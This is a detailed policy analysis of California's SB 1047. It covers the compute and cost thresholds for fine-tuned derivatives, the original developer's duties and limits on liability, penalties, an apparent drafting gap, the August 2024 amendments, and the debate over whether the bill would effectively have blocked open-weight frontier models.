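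The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also closed a loophole in the bill. According to its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties but didn't require that anyone other than the original developer own or operate them. A developer could have copied its own model onto different machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee's text applied the duties to both covered models and covered model derivatives.

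In August, Wiener's amendments added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, described this as a permanent threshold to protect the open-source ecosystem. As with the thresholds for newly trained models, a state agency could change the FLOP figure starting in 2027 but not the dollar figure, which was indexed to inflation.

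### The committee's doubt

The committee's staff wrote the fine-tuning threshold into the bill but doubted that it was set at the right level. The threshold, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is nearly a third of the 10^26 FLOP that made a model covered. Below it, the original developer had to vouch for the model no matter how others had changed it, and the staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible."

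Their evidence was that GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, while about 200,000 are enough to begin changing a model's behavior. Thirty percent of the original computation corresponds to about 3.9 trillion tokens, so the developer of such a model would have been responsible for modifications using up to about 20 million times as many tokens as the smallest that make a noticeable difference.

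The comparison shows how much fine-tuning someone could do before counting as a developer, but not where the threshold should have been. Lowering it to 200,000 tokens would have made almost every hobbyist who adapted a covered model a developer, who would have had to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor. Lowering it without giving fine-tuners any duties would have left nobody responsible under the bill. The staff did neither and instead let the new Frontier Model Division revise the threshold from 2027, when there might be better evidence of how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

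Mowshowitz argued more bluntly that ending a developer's responsibility at the first change would amount to having no rules for open models, because developers can easily add precautions that users can just as easily remove. I find this persuasive for cheap modifications, such as stripping out a model's refusals, which any developer can foresee and test for. The argument is much weaker for a $30 million retraining project on data the original developer has never seen.

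### Three fine-tunes

Suppose three people download the same covered model and spend $50,000, $9 million and $15 million, respectively, on fine-tuning it. The table uses the earlier assumptions of $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. The last column shows the results if the agency lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and prices stayed the same.

| Cost of fine-tuning | Computation | Responsible under the initial threshold | Responsible if the threshold fell to 10^25 FLOP |
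|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP | Original developer | Original developer |
| $9 million | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Original developer | Original developer |
| $15 million | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Original developer | Fine-tuner |

On a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the $50,000 fine-tuning job pays for about 15 billion tokens, some 74,000 times the amount that begins to change behavior. A small company could do this, and the bill would impose no duties on it, though ordinary criminal and negligence law would still apply.

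The $15 million result is less obvious. Responsibility passed to a fine-tuner only if they exceeded both thresholds, and at $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million. The price would have had to fall to $0.72 an hour before $15 million bought enough computation, and below $0.48 before the $10 million condition made any difference. Summaries of the bill, including the short version of Mowshowitz's guide, often treated $10 million as the point where responsibility passed to the fine-tuner. His guide mentions the FLOP condition further on, and he presumed that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million by January 2027, which would have made his shorthand accurate.

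Until then, the $10 million condition mainly limited the agency. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have had no effect. The fine-tuner who spent $9 million would not have become a developer under any threshold the agency set.

Calvin explains that the August text made a person a developer only if that person's own fine-tuning crossed the thresholds, because someone who downloads an open-weight model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. If three unconnected companies each spend $15 million fine-tuning the same copy, one after another, they use about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The copy has then had too much fine-tuning to be a derivative, but no single company has done enough to become its developer, and the enrolled text doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for it. Calvin and Mowshowitz both expected courts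 to recognize when companies had split the work on purpose, but neither discussed companies that did so by accident.

### What the original developer owed

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) divides the original developer's duties for derivatives roughly into those before and after release. Duties that continue after release, such as shutdown and incident reporting, cover only derivatives the developer controls. The main duties before release also cover derivatives it doesn't control, since the developer can still decide not to publish the model.

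SB 1047 required a developer's safety and security protocol to include a procedure for testing whether the model and its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to describe in detail how the tests assessed "post-training modifications," which the bill defined broadly enough to include fine-tuning, removing safeguards, giving the model tools or data, and building it into other software. In practice, an open-weight developer would have had to attack its own model before release, much as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

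Under SB 1047, the original developer's protocol also had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another covered model in a way that might lead to critical harm. The original developer therefore had to consider this risk in advance, even for a fine-tune large enough that whoever made it would count as the new model's developer.

Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. This duty was the hardest for open-weight developers to meet, because users can remove many safeguards by fine-tuning the model.

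Ben Brooks (2024) made the strongest complaint about this duty in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He wrote that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their model to cause $500 million in losses, even after "ten million dollars of modification by sophisticated bad actors." The bill required only reasonable care, and it didn't cover every kind of economic loss. But Brooks understated the amount of modification, because at 2024 prices the original developer remained responsible until the fine-tuning cost roughly $42 million.

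**Attribution.** The developer had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible," that people could trace the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harms, to the model or derivative involved. Brooks compared this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write, and argued that it would require surveillance incompatible with open release.

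His comparison fits the 5 June text better than the text he was criticizing. The earlier version required developers to make harms traceable to "any user responsible" as well as to the model, which would have been very difficult without monitoring users. After the committee removed the reference to users, a developer could try to comply by building a statistical watermark into the model's outputs, which requires no monitoring. A fine-tuner may be able to remove the watermark, but developers had to do only what was reasonably possible.

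The 72-hour duty to report safety incidents covered the model and any derivative the developer controlled. Incidents included malicious use and the failure of controls on modifying a model, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This duty would not have covered most misuse of a stranger's fine-tuned copy. The developer's annual statement of compliance was broader, since it had to assess the critical harms that derivatives might reasonably cause, including derivatives the developer did not control.

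### Limits on liability

The bill limited the original developer's liability mainly through its definition of critical harm. Until August, the definition covered harms that a model or derivative "caused or enabled." The August amendments changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" and excluded any harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

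In Calvin's example, a criminal modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer isn't responsible. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause," meaning the harm would not have happened without it.

That test alone would not protect a developer very well. If an attacker uses a downloaded model to write one routine email during a long operation, the attack could conceivably have failed without the email, but few people would say the model materially enabled it. Mowshowitz read "materially" as requiring a contribution that was both significant and necessary to the attack. But the bill never defined the word, so a court would have had to decide how much contribution was enough.

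A second exclusion in the 5 June text concerned information that people could already find elsewhere. It covered any harm that someone could have caused without significantly more difficulty by using no covered model, or only one with a limited duty exemption. The committee's staff thought this far too broad. They gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose creator might escape responsibility because he could have used a knife himself.

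The committee narrowed the exclusion to harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible." Its staff admitted that this was imperfect, partly because another advanced AI system might have put the information online. The August text required the information to be reasonably accessible to an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. Calvin explains that the exclusion would not apply if a model helped release a bioweapon by combining obscure virology papers, even if every paper was public, because an ordinary person couldn't have combined them.

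Smaller models would have broadened the exclusion over time, because a model below the bill's thresholds counted as another source. Once people could easily get an answer from a small open-weight model, the developer of a covered model would not have been responsible if its model gave the same answer.

The third exclusion applied when someone combined a covered model with other software, such as a second model. The developer was not responsible for the resulting harm unless its own model had made the other software materially more capable of causing it. For example, if a criminal added a covered model to an existing hacking program, the damage done by the program would not count if the model only translated its menus, but would count if the model found the security flaws that the program exploited.

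These exclusions help the original developer most when the fine-tune is large. Someone who spends $50,000 removing refusals relies almost entirely on abilities the original developer gave the model, so any resulting catastrophe would be hard to separate from the decision to publish. If a fine-tuner instead spends $15 million teaching the model a dangerous skill from private data, the fine-tuner has added much of the danger, and the original developer could argue that its own contribution was not material. That argument might still fail if the skill depended on the model's general competence, which the fine-tuner could not have afforded to create.

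### Penalties

For a developer's first violation, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The committee's June analysis had described the percentages as applying to the entire cost of developing the model except labor. The final bill's measure is easier to check because it depends on market prices for cloud computing instead of a company's accounts.

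The August amendments restricted these penalties to violations in 2026 or later that harmed people or property, involved theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer published a model after careless testing and nothing went wrong, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order a change in its conduct but generally could not collect a percentage penalty. This gave developers some of the room for honest mistakes they had argued for, but it also made the largest penalties unavailable until harm had happened or was close.

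The bill's penalties were small compared with the damages a developer could owe. Suppose a stranger fine-tunes the $100 million model for $50,000 and uses it in a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage to a power grid. If the developer had taken reasonable care and had no good reason to expect this, it would owe nothing under the bill. If it had skipped obvious tests and that failure caused the damage, it could owe a $10 million penalty and up to $500 million in compensatory damages. A court could also award the state's legal costs and, for especially bad conduct, punitive damages.

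Open-weight licenses usually disclaim responsibility for what users do, but section 22606 voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. The California Chamber of Commerce had wanted malicious users to be held liable instead. Those users could still face prosecution and lawsuits under other laws, but the developer would remain liable for its own failure to take care.

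### A gap in the definition

The enrolled bill's definition of a covered model derivative appears to contain a drafting error. Section 22602(f)(3) includes a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding three times 10^25" operations, "the cost of which ... exceeds ten million dollars." Read literally, a fine-tune had to be both below the compute threshold and above the cost threshold to count as a derivative. AGORA reproduces this wording.

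This doesn't match the definition of a covered model. A fine-tune had to pass both thresholds to become a new covered model, so it should have remained a derivative if it fell short of either one. The drafters needed to write "or costs no more than $10 million." They seem to have copied the cost clause from one definition into the other without reversing it. They also didn't copy the inflation adjustment, so the two $10 million figures would have diverged starting in 2026.

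Read literally, the definition still covers the $15 million fine-tune in the table. But the $50,000 and $9 million versions are neither derivatives nor new covered models, so the original developer would no longer have explicit duties for the cheap modifications it could most easily foresee.

Nobody appears to have pointed this out publicly. Mowshowitz, who went through the bill clause by clause in August, did not discuss the definition and concluded that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. The unsigned summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Both accounts match what the legislature almost certainly meant. The committee's June text had no cost condition for derivatives, and Foley's July summary did not mention one. Calvin explained the August threshold as a way to spare small fine-tuners,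 not the companies whose models they used.

Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court had to interpret the definition. California courts normally begin with a law's ordinary wording, but they can depart from it to avoid an absurd result, and they consult committee analyses when the wording is ambiguous. A judge could have found the definition ambiguous by reading the cost clause as part of the description of the threshold, so that "not exceeding" applied to the whole phrase. That reading is grammatically awkward, but it gives the definition its intended meaning.

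The literal reading also leads to a result that legislators probably didn't intend. Suppose a company trains a model for $150 million, spends another $5 million fine-tuning it into a chat assistant, and releases only the assistant. If the second stage counts as fine-tuning, the product the public uses isn't a derivative, and the company could claim that the release prohibition doesn't apply to it.

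The Attorney General could have replied that the assistant was itself a covered model, because the computation used to make it included the original model's training. That reasoning would cover the assistant, but it would also make every other copy of the original a covered model, and the bill's separate definition of derivatives would have been unnecessary.

A developer facing a large penalty would have argued that companies are entitled to rely on the words the legislature passed. A court might have had some sympathy, since the state made the mistake. But I think it would probably have adopted the intended reading, because the literal one defeats so much of the bill.

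A win would have given the developer only limited protection. The bill required developers to test the original model for post-training modifications, however little those modifications cost. Its definition of critical harm also included harms that the original model materially enabled, so a developer that carelessly published a dangerous model could still have been liable for what someone did with a $50,000 fine-tune of it.

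## The August 2024 amendments: what open-source groups asked for and got

SB 1047 went through its last major rewrite in August 2024. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments from Wiener. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked for changes in a letter on 8 August defending open-source AI. Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' weights, had asked for changes in a letter on 23 July. Both letters addressed the 3 July text, so comparing that text with the enrolled bill shows what each side got. The comparison can't show who persuaded Wiener, because his office was also talking to many other groups.

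### The letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

The three groups made four main requests in their letter, which Mozilla (2024) published in full. First, they asked legislators for a fuller definition of "reasonable assurance," written in consultation with open-source developers, academics and businesses. Under the July text, reproduced by LegiScan, a developer's safety and security protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only explanation of the phrase was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty," which the groups called open-ended.

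Legislators met the request by another route, replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." Calvin describes reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Courts have long experience of asking what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place. The enrolled text, which AGORA reproduces, also lists four considerations for judging a developer's care:

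- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks.

None of the four points is conclusive. The July text had included similar points as material for model jury instructions, which California's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt. The August amendments put them into the law itself.

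The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care shifted the standard from what a developer could conclude about its model to how the developer behaved. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and no existing test can settle whether outsiders could fine-tune the model to help make a pathogen. The July text required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results" that would provide reasonable assurance about both the model and its derivatives, so the developer could not have written a valid protocol. The enrolled text required a testing procedure that evaluated the risk with reasonable care, so the best available tests might have been enough.

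The amendments kept the release prohibition, which still barred publication if the remaining risk was unreasonable, however careful the developer had been. But they narrowed the prohibition from covering a risk that the model "can" cause critical harm to a risk that it "will" cause or materially enable such harm.

The third consideration could also have worked against open-weight developers. Most developers of similarly powerful models would have been closed companies, whose protocols can include monitoring customers. The bill did not specify whether a court should count the lack of monitoring against an open-weight developer or accept that open release makes monitoring impossible.

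The groups' second request concerned duties to certify outcomes. They argued that the developer of a general-purpose open model can't give an assurance that nobody will misuse it, just as the maker of a word processor can't give an assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They particularly objected to the requirement for test results on derivatives.

Legislators partly met this request. They softened the testing requirement and replaced the certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement of compliance. They also let developers record the details of specific tests before release, whereas the July text had required this before training. But developers still had to test for the risks of derivatives, including derivatives that unrelated parties might make.

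In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) had already replied to the word-processor argument, using a laptop as its example. It agreed that courts shouldn't hold a laptop manufacturer responsible for a terrorist's plans, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent them. But it argued that a model is different because developers can in principle train it to refuse destructive requests. This argument works better for closed models than for open ones, whose users can train the refusals away. Still, an open-weight developer can test a model for dangerous abilities and decide not to publish it, while the maker of a word processor has no comparable warning.

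Third, the groups asked for clear rules on how the Frontier Model Division would update the thresholds for covered models. They wanted regular updates, consultation with the open-source community and others, and a requirement to relax the criteria as models proved not to cause critical harms.

The bill already required annual updates and input from the open-source community. The part of the request that would have changed the bill was a duty to relax the thresholds, and legislators never added it. The thresholds were supposed to cover models that posed significant risk, so an agency that found a class of models harmless would have had good reason to exempt it, but the bill didn't say what evidence of safety would be enough.

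Anthropic had proposed a stronger restriction, under which the state could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That would have prevented an agency from extending the law to smaller open-weight models and given the three groups much of what they wanted. Legislators didn't adopt it.

Finally, the groups asked for a broader definition of an "open-source artificial intelligence model." They pointed out that developers often attach legal or technical limits to their releases to discourage illegal or unsafe use, and that models with these limits might not count as free to modify and redistribute. They suggested working with a body such as the Open Source Initiative on a definition covering the full range of openly available AI, although that organization's own standard is stricter than the bill's.

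Legislators deleted the definition. The July text had used the term only to describe the work of an open-source advisory committee, which the August amendments removed. No developer lost an exemption, because the definition had never provided one. But the request failed, and the final bill contained no legal category for open models.

### What Anthropic asked for

In its letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, Anthropic wanted the bill to focus less on prescribing precautions and more on holding companies responsible when inadequate precautions contributed to a catastrophe. The next table compares Anthropic's requests with the enrolled text.

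| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly met: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions did not |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let another agency only raise the thresholds | Partly met: the Division went, but the other agency could move compute thresholds either way |
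| Drop uniform price lists for models and computing | Met |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly met: contractors got lighter duties |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test procedures | Partly met: specific tests due before release, not before training |
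| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer finishes its assessment | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Exclude military and intelligence uses from critical harm, and remove its catch-all category | Refused, apart from an exception for conflicts with federal contracts |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years | Met |
| Treat a fine-tune as a new model above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: $10 million, combined with the compute threshold |
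| Replace deletion of weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly met: deletion was no longer a named remedy |
| Allow 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report incidents | Refused |

Anthropic got five of these fifteen requests in full and six in part. It later described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill," which seems about right.

The largest concessions in the package match Anthropic's letter more closely than the open-source groups' letter. In their letter, the three groups didn't ask legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, limit civil penalties to cases of harm, or stop naming deletion as a remedy. They didn't ask for a dollar threshold for fine-tuning either, although Calvin lists the $10 million figure among the amendments for open source. Open-source advocates may have raised these points in meetings, but in the two letters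 they come from Anthropic, whose models are closed. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

Anthropic also had more to offer in return. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all its changes, and said it might or might not if they made only some. The open-source groups offered to keep working on the text but did not promise to support the bill, and they wanted changes to its "fundamental structure." A legislator with few allies in the industry therefore had an obvious reason to negotiate with Anthropic first.

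### What the bill gave up

The Frontier Model Division, supervised by the Board of Frontier Models, would have reviewed developers' certifications, advised the Attorney General on violations, published anonymized incident reports and charged fees to cover its costs. The amendments gave three of its jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Developers would no longer have owed the fees, but the enrolled bill also sent incident reports to the Attorney General without requiring their publication. Published reports would have informed the public, including open-weight developers, who often can't observe misuse of their models directly and could have learned from other companies' incidents.

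Legislators removed the perjury penalty, so the bill no longer expanded criminal liability. The Attorney General could still bring a civil case against a developer that lied in its statement of compliance and, as Calvin notes, existing law covers false documents submitted to public agencies.

The new limit on civil penalties mattered more. Penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat, so an open-weight developer could no longer be fined $10 million or more for a paperwork failure on a harmless model.

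The change to court orders was less clearly a concession. Legislators removed full shutdown and deletion as named remedies, but they also removed the condition that the model had to have caused harm or posed an imminent risk before a court could order them. The enrolled text allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief a court considered appropriate, so a court could still have ordered a shutdown.

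Calvin answers that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. For an open-weight developer, the most serious order would have been one blocking a release. Because published weights can't be recalled, the Attorney General would have had an easier time arguing irreparable injury against an open release than against a closed one.

Mowshowitz thought some of these changes weakened the bill's protections to meet objections, though he still considered it the best light-touch bill supporters would ever get. Other August amendments made the bill stricter. Annual outside audits would have begun in 2026 instead of 2028, a year before the deadline for the state's binding rules on how to conduct them. The ban on releasing dangerous models now also covered a company's internal use of them, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Developers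 would also have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which the July text would have sent to the Division. This would have helped independent researchers, who often work with open models.

### An advisory committee lost, a board seat kept

When legislators cut the Frontier Model Division from the bill, they also cut its advisory committee for open-source AI. The committee would have written evaluation guidelines for developers of open-source models that couldn't cause critical harm, advised the legislature on incentives, such as tax credits, for open-source models below the bill's thresholds, and advised the Division on future policy. Its powers were modest, but it was the only body in the bill devoted to open-source AI, and the only one with a mandate to suggest ways of helping it.

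The open-source community kept its seat on the Board of Frontier Models, but the board grew from five members to nine, so the seat's share of the votes fell from a fifth to a ninth. The new seats added experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, who may worry more about open release than open-source developers do.

The open-source seat still mattered because the agency's regulations and guidance needed the board's approval. A new rule barred members from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. That would have kept a Meta shareholder out of the seat once Meta trained a covered model, leaving it to someone from a university, a nonprofit or a smaller company. The amendments also required the agency to consider the open-source community's views when it wrote rules for auditors, as it already had to do for the thresholds. CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster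 that the three groups had praised, moved to the University of California.

### Who changed position

Anthropic's position shifted most clearly. On 21 August, the company wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). It particularly valued the requirement that companies adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, because some companies had no protocol and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

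Anthropic still worried that the auditing rules and the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions might lead to enforcement before any harm occurred. It also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it thought had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Neither of its 2024 letters mentions open-weight models, so its change of mind is not evidence that the amendments had answered the open-source objections.

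The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution also became more favorable to the bill. In *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, he said he would sign the amended version, though he had considered withdrawing his tentative support when he thought the bill gave the Board of Frontier Models too much power. He mistakenly said that legislators had removed the board. They had removed the Frontier Model Division and kept the board, with more members.

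Two better-known figures spoke up for the bill in late August. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, reported that Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, supported it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied to Musk by asking what evidence there was that the bill would restrict open weights. According to Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate*, his charitable reading was that the bill aimed to ensure safety testing and prevent the release of models with dangerous capabilities.

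Buterin also liked the bill's separate category of "critical harm," which distinguished catastrophes from other bad effects of AI, according to bitbank's *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持*. The bill had contained that category and the testing duties before August, so his reasons don't show that the amendments persuaded him. He also wasn't speaking for an organization that publishes models.

After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but still asked Newsom to consider the serious harm that the bill might do to open source. Its one specific example was that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee the compute thresholds without being required to update them as AI proved safe. Legislators had refused the 8 August request for such a requirement. Mozilla issued the statement alone, so it doesn't show what EleutherAI or Hugging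 Face thought of the final text.

The AI Alliance supported a veto and said that its concerns from May remained, but it didn't discuss the amendments. It expected the bill to burden open-source development, limit startups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary systems. On 19 August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted the Alliance's spring complaint about models of "similar performance," more than two months after legislators had dropped the performance test.

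Before the August amendments, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would endanger the open-source models that startups relied on, depend on "standards that do not exist" and divide regulation among the states (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). The change to requiring reasonable care partly addressed the lack of standards, because a court could compare a developer's conduct with that of its peers. No amendment to a California bill could have resolved his objection to state-by-state regulation, and Meta remained opposed.

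Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, had criticized the bill since its introduction. He called Anthropic's July letter sensible and had hoped for a compromise, but the result disappointed him. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that the Frontier Model Division had effectively survived, because state guidance could become binding in practice. His worry was reasonable, since developers did have to consider that guidance.

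Ball also feared that courts would in effect impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, especially on open-weight developers. He thought Anthropic had wanted the quality of a developer's protocol to largely decide whether it was liable, though he admitted that some people disputed this reading. Anthropic's letter supports him only in part. In its outline, Anthropic made liability depend on whether the protocol fell short and contributed to the catastrophe, but in its list of amendments it asked only for the protocol to be "a factor," and legislators adopted that weaker version. Under the enrolled text, a developer still had to have failed to take reasonable care to be liable, so Ball's fear was really about how a jury would apply that standard after a disaster.

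Ball's complaint about trade-offs was more specific to open models. Protecting a model against hostile fine-tuning might also make it perform worse, and the bill didn't specify how much performance a developer had to give up. Negligence law partly addresses this, because courts can weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it reduces. But a developer would have had to guess how a court would weigh them before releasing the model.

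He conceded that if frontier models became dangerous to release, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. But he didn't think the evidence showed that they were dangerous yet, and he didn't want to legislate on predictions. Redrafting the liability clauses could not have settled that disagreement. He also suspected that he was reacting partly to the prospect of any compromise on a bill he had always considered fundamentally flawed.

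Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), credited Wiener with "great improvements," including the public reports, but still urged the Assembly to reject the bill. They believed it would encourage developers to keep highly capable models closed, and they argued that someone in another state could publish a dangerous derivative that Californians could download. This is a good argument against expecting one state to control every modified copy, but a weaker one against imposing duties on a large California company before it publishes the original.

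## Would SB 1047 have banned open-weight frontier models in practice?

The enrolled SB 1047 let developers ignore copies that other people had downloaded, but it still restricted which models they could release. Section 22603(c) barred a developer from making a covered model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Opponents argued that developers of the most capable models could obey this rule only by keeping their weights private. If so, the bill would have ended the open release of frontier models without explicitly banning it.

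The argument has five steps:

1. A developer may not release a covered model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from modified copies.
2. A company that serves a dangerous model through an API can reduce the risk by training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and closing the accounts of people who misuse it.
3. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals and filters, and has no account to close.
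4. The risk of publishing the weights therefore depends on what the model can do without those safeguards.
5. Once a model is capable enough, that risk is unreasonable, and the developer can comply only by not publishing.

Few people on either side disputed that users can remove a model's refusals after downloading its weights. The two sides disagreed about how capable a model must be before publishing its weights becomes unreasonable, and about whether a developer could tell in advance.

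### The case that the bill was a ban

Timothy Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, made the argument in July 2024, when the bill still required "reasonable assurance" about a model and its derivatives. He compared Meta to a truck manufacturer. Someone can turn a truck into a bomb with fertilizer and diesel fuel. If the manufacturer had to certify that nobody would do this, it might have to stop selling trucks.

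This comparison is unfair to the bill, which even in July required assurance only against unreasonable risks. Few people think truck bombs make it unreasonable to sell trucks. Lee's better point was that a model that helps attackers break into computers also helps defenders find the same flaws, and the defensive uses might far outweigh the harm. He could not tell whether a court would let Meta count those benefits. He wrote that when some readings of a law carry millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer tells the client to be cautious, which for Meta would mean not publishing models above the thresholds. He thought the result could be a market with strong proprietary models and much weaker open-weight ones.

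Dean Ball wrote after the August amendments, so his objections apply to nearly the final wording. In Hyperdimensional, he argued that the bill made open-source AI "challenging, if not impossible" for future frontier models, though not for those of 2024. He pointed to the annual statement of compliance, in which a developer had to assess the risk that its own protocol would fail to prevent critical harms. An open-weight developer would in effect have had to tell the Attorney General every year that its models were less secure than closed ones, and Ball expected others to use that admission against it. An honest statement probably would have included such an admission, although closed developers would have had to disclose weaknesses too.

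In SB 1047's enrolled text, which AGORA reproduces, instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure count as a critical harm only if the attack causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Ball wrongly treated "providing precise instructions" for such an attack as a critical harm in itself, and observed that users can trick nearly any model into doing that.

The AI Alliance said in May 2024 that the bill seemed "intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level." This was a reasonable reading of the spring text, but by August legislators had dropped the performance test and narrowed the shutdown requirement.

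The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* from R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, addressed a version of the bill with the $100 million threshold. The letter accepted that the bill would ban no existing open model but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. It also complained that computing prices fall so fast that a competitor could train an equivalent model six months later and escape regulation entirely. If so, an open-weight developer could have lawfully matched the frontier by waiting six months, and the bill would have delayed open-weight frontier models rather than phased them out.

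Representative Zoe Lofgren made the most direct prediction in a letter of 7 August 2024, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She expected developers to stop releasing open models because they could be held liable for other people's misuse. She also pointed out that nobody had yet developed standardized tests that a developer could use to determine with confidence whether its model could cause a critical harm.

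### What section 22603(c) prohibited

Several duties in section 22603 require a developer to take reasonable care, and section 22606 lists considerations for judging whether it did. The release prohibition depends on the size of the risk and doesn't mention care. On a literal reading, a developer that ran every available test but still missed a danger could violate the prohibition despite meeting its duties of care.

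A court would probably have brought the two standards closer together. American negligence law traditionally treats a risk as unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct that creates it, judged by what a reasonable person could have known at the time. If a California court had read the bill this way, an undetectable danger would not have counted against the developer, and Meta could have relied on the defensive benefits that Lee described. But the bill didn't define "unreasonable," so this reading wasn't guaranteed.

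The weighing might work like this. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth $200 million a year and adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so publishing looks reasonable. Now suppose that publishing instead adds a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or $1 billion at an assumed $10 million per life, which is five times the benefits. The pandemic is ten times less likely than the cyberattack, but the risk is unreasonable because the harm is so much larger.

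Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely. The example does suggest that biological weapons would have triggered the prohibition well before ordinary hacking did.

The August change from "can" to "will" helped open-weight developers. To block a release, the Attorney General would have had to show both that the model could help someone build a weapon and that there was a serious enough chance somebody would use it that way and succeed. That chance depends on how many people want to build a weapon, what they still lack, and whether the model supplies it.

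The wording on derivatives was looser. The prohibition covered a risk from "the covered model or covered model derivative," which could mean only the version the developer releases or could include any version someone later makes from it. On either reading, a developer would have had to consider what attackers could turn its model into. If someone removes the refusals from a published model and uses it to build a weapon, the published model has arguably still materially enabled the harm.

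### The replies

Supporters often answered that no open-weight model of 2024 met the thresholds. Wiener said so in a 1 July letter to the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the AI Alliance had said the same in May. The bill would therefore not have removed existing models from the internet. But Lee, Ball and the Alliance were worried about later models, and training Llama 3.1 405B had already taken more than a third of the threshold amount of compute.

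In his letter *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said it was false that the bill's "kill switch" and safety evaluations would together effectively ban open releases. He discussed the shutdown requirement, the open-source advisory council and the board seat, but did not explain how a developer could still publish an open-weight model after evaluations found it dangerous without its safeguards.

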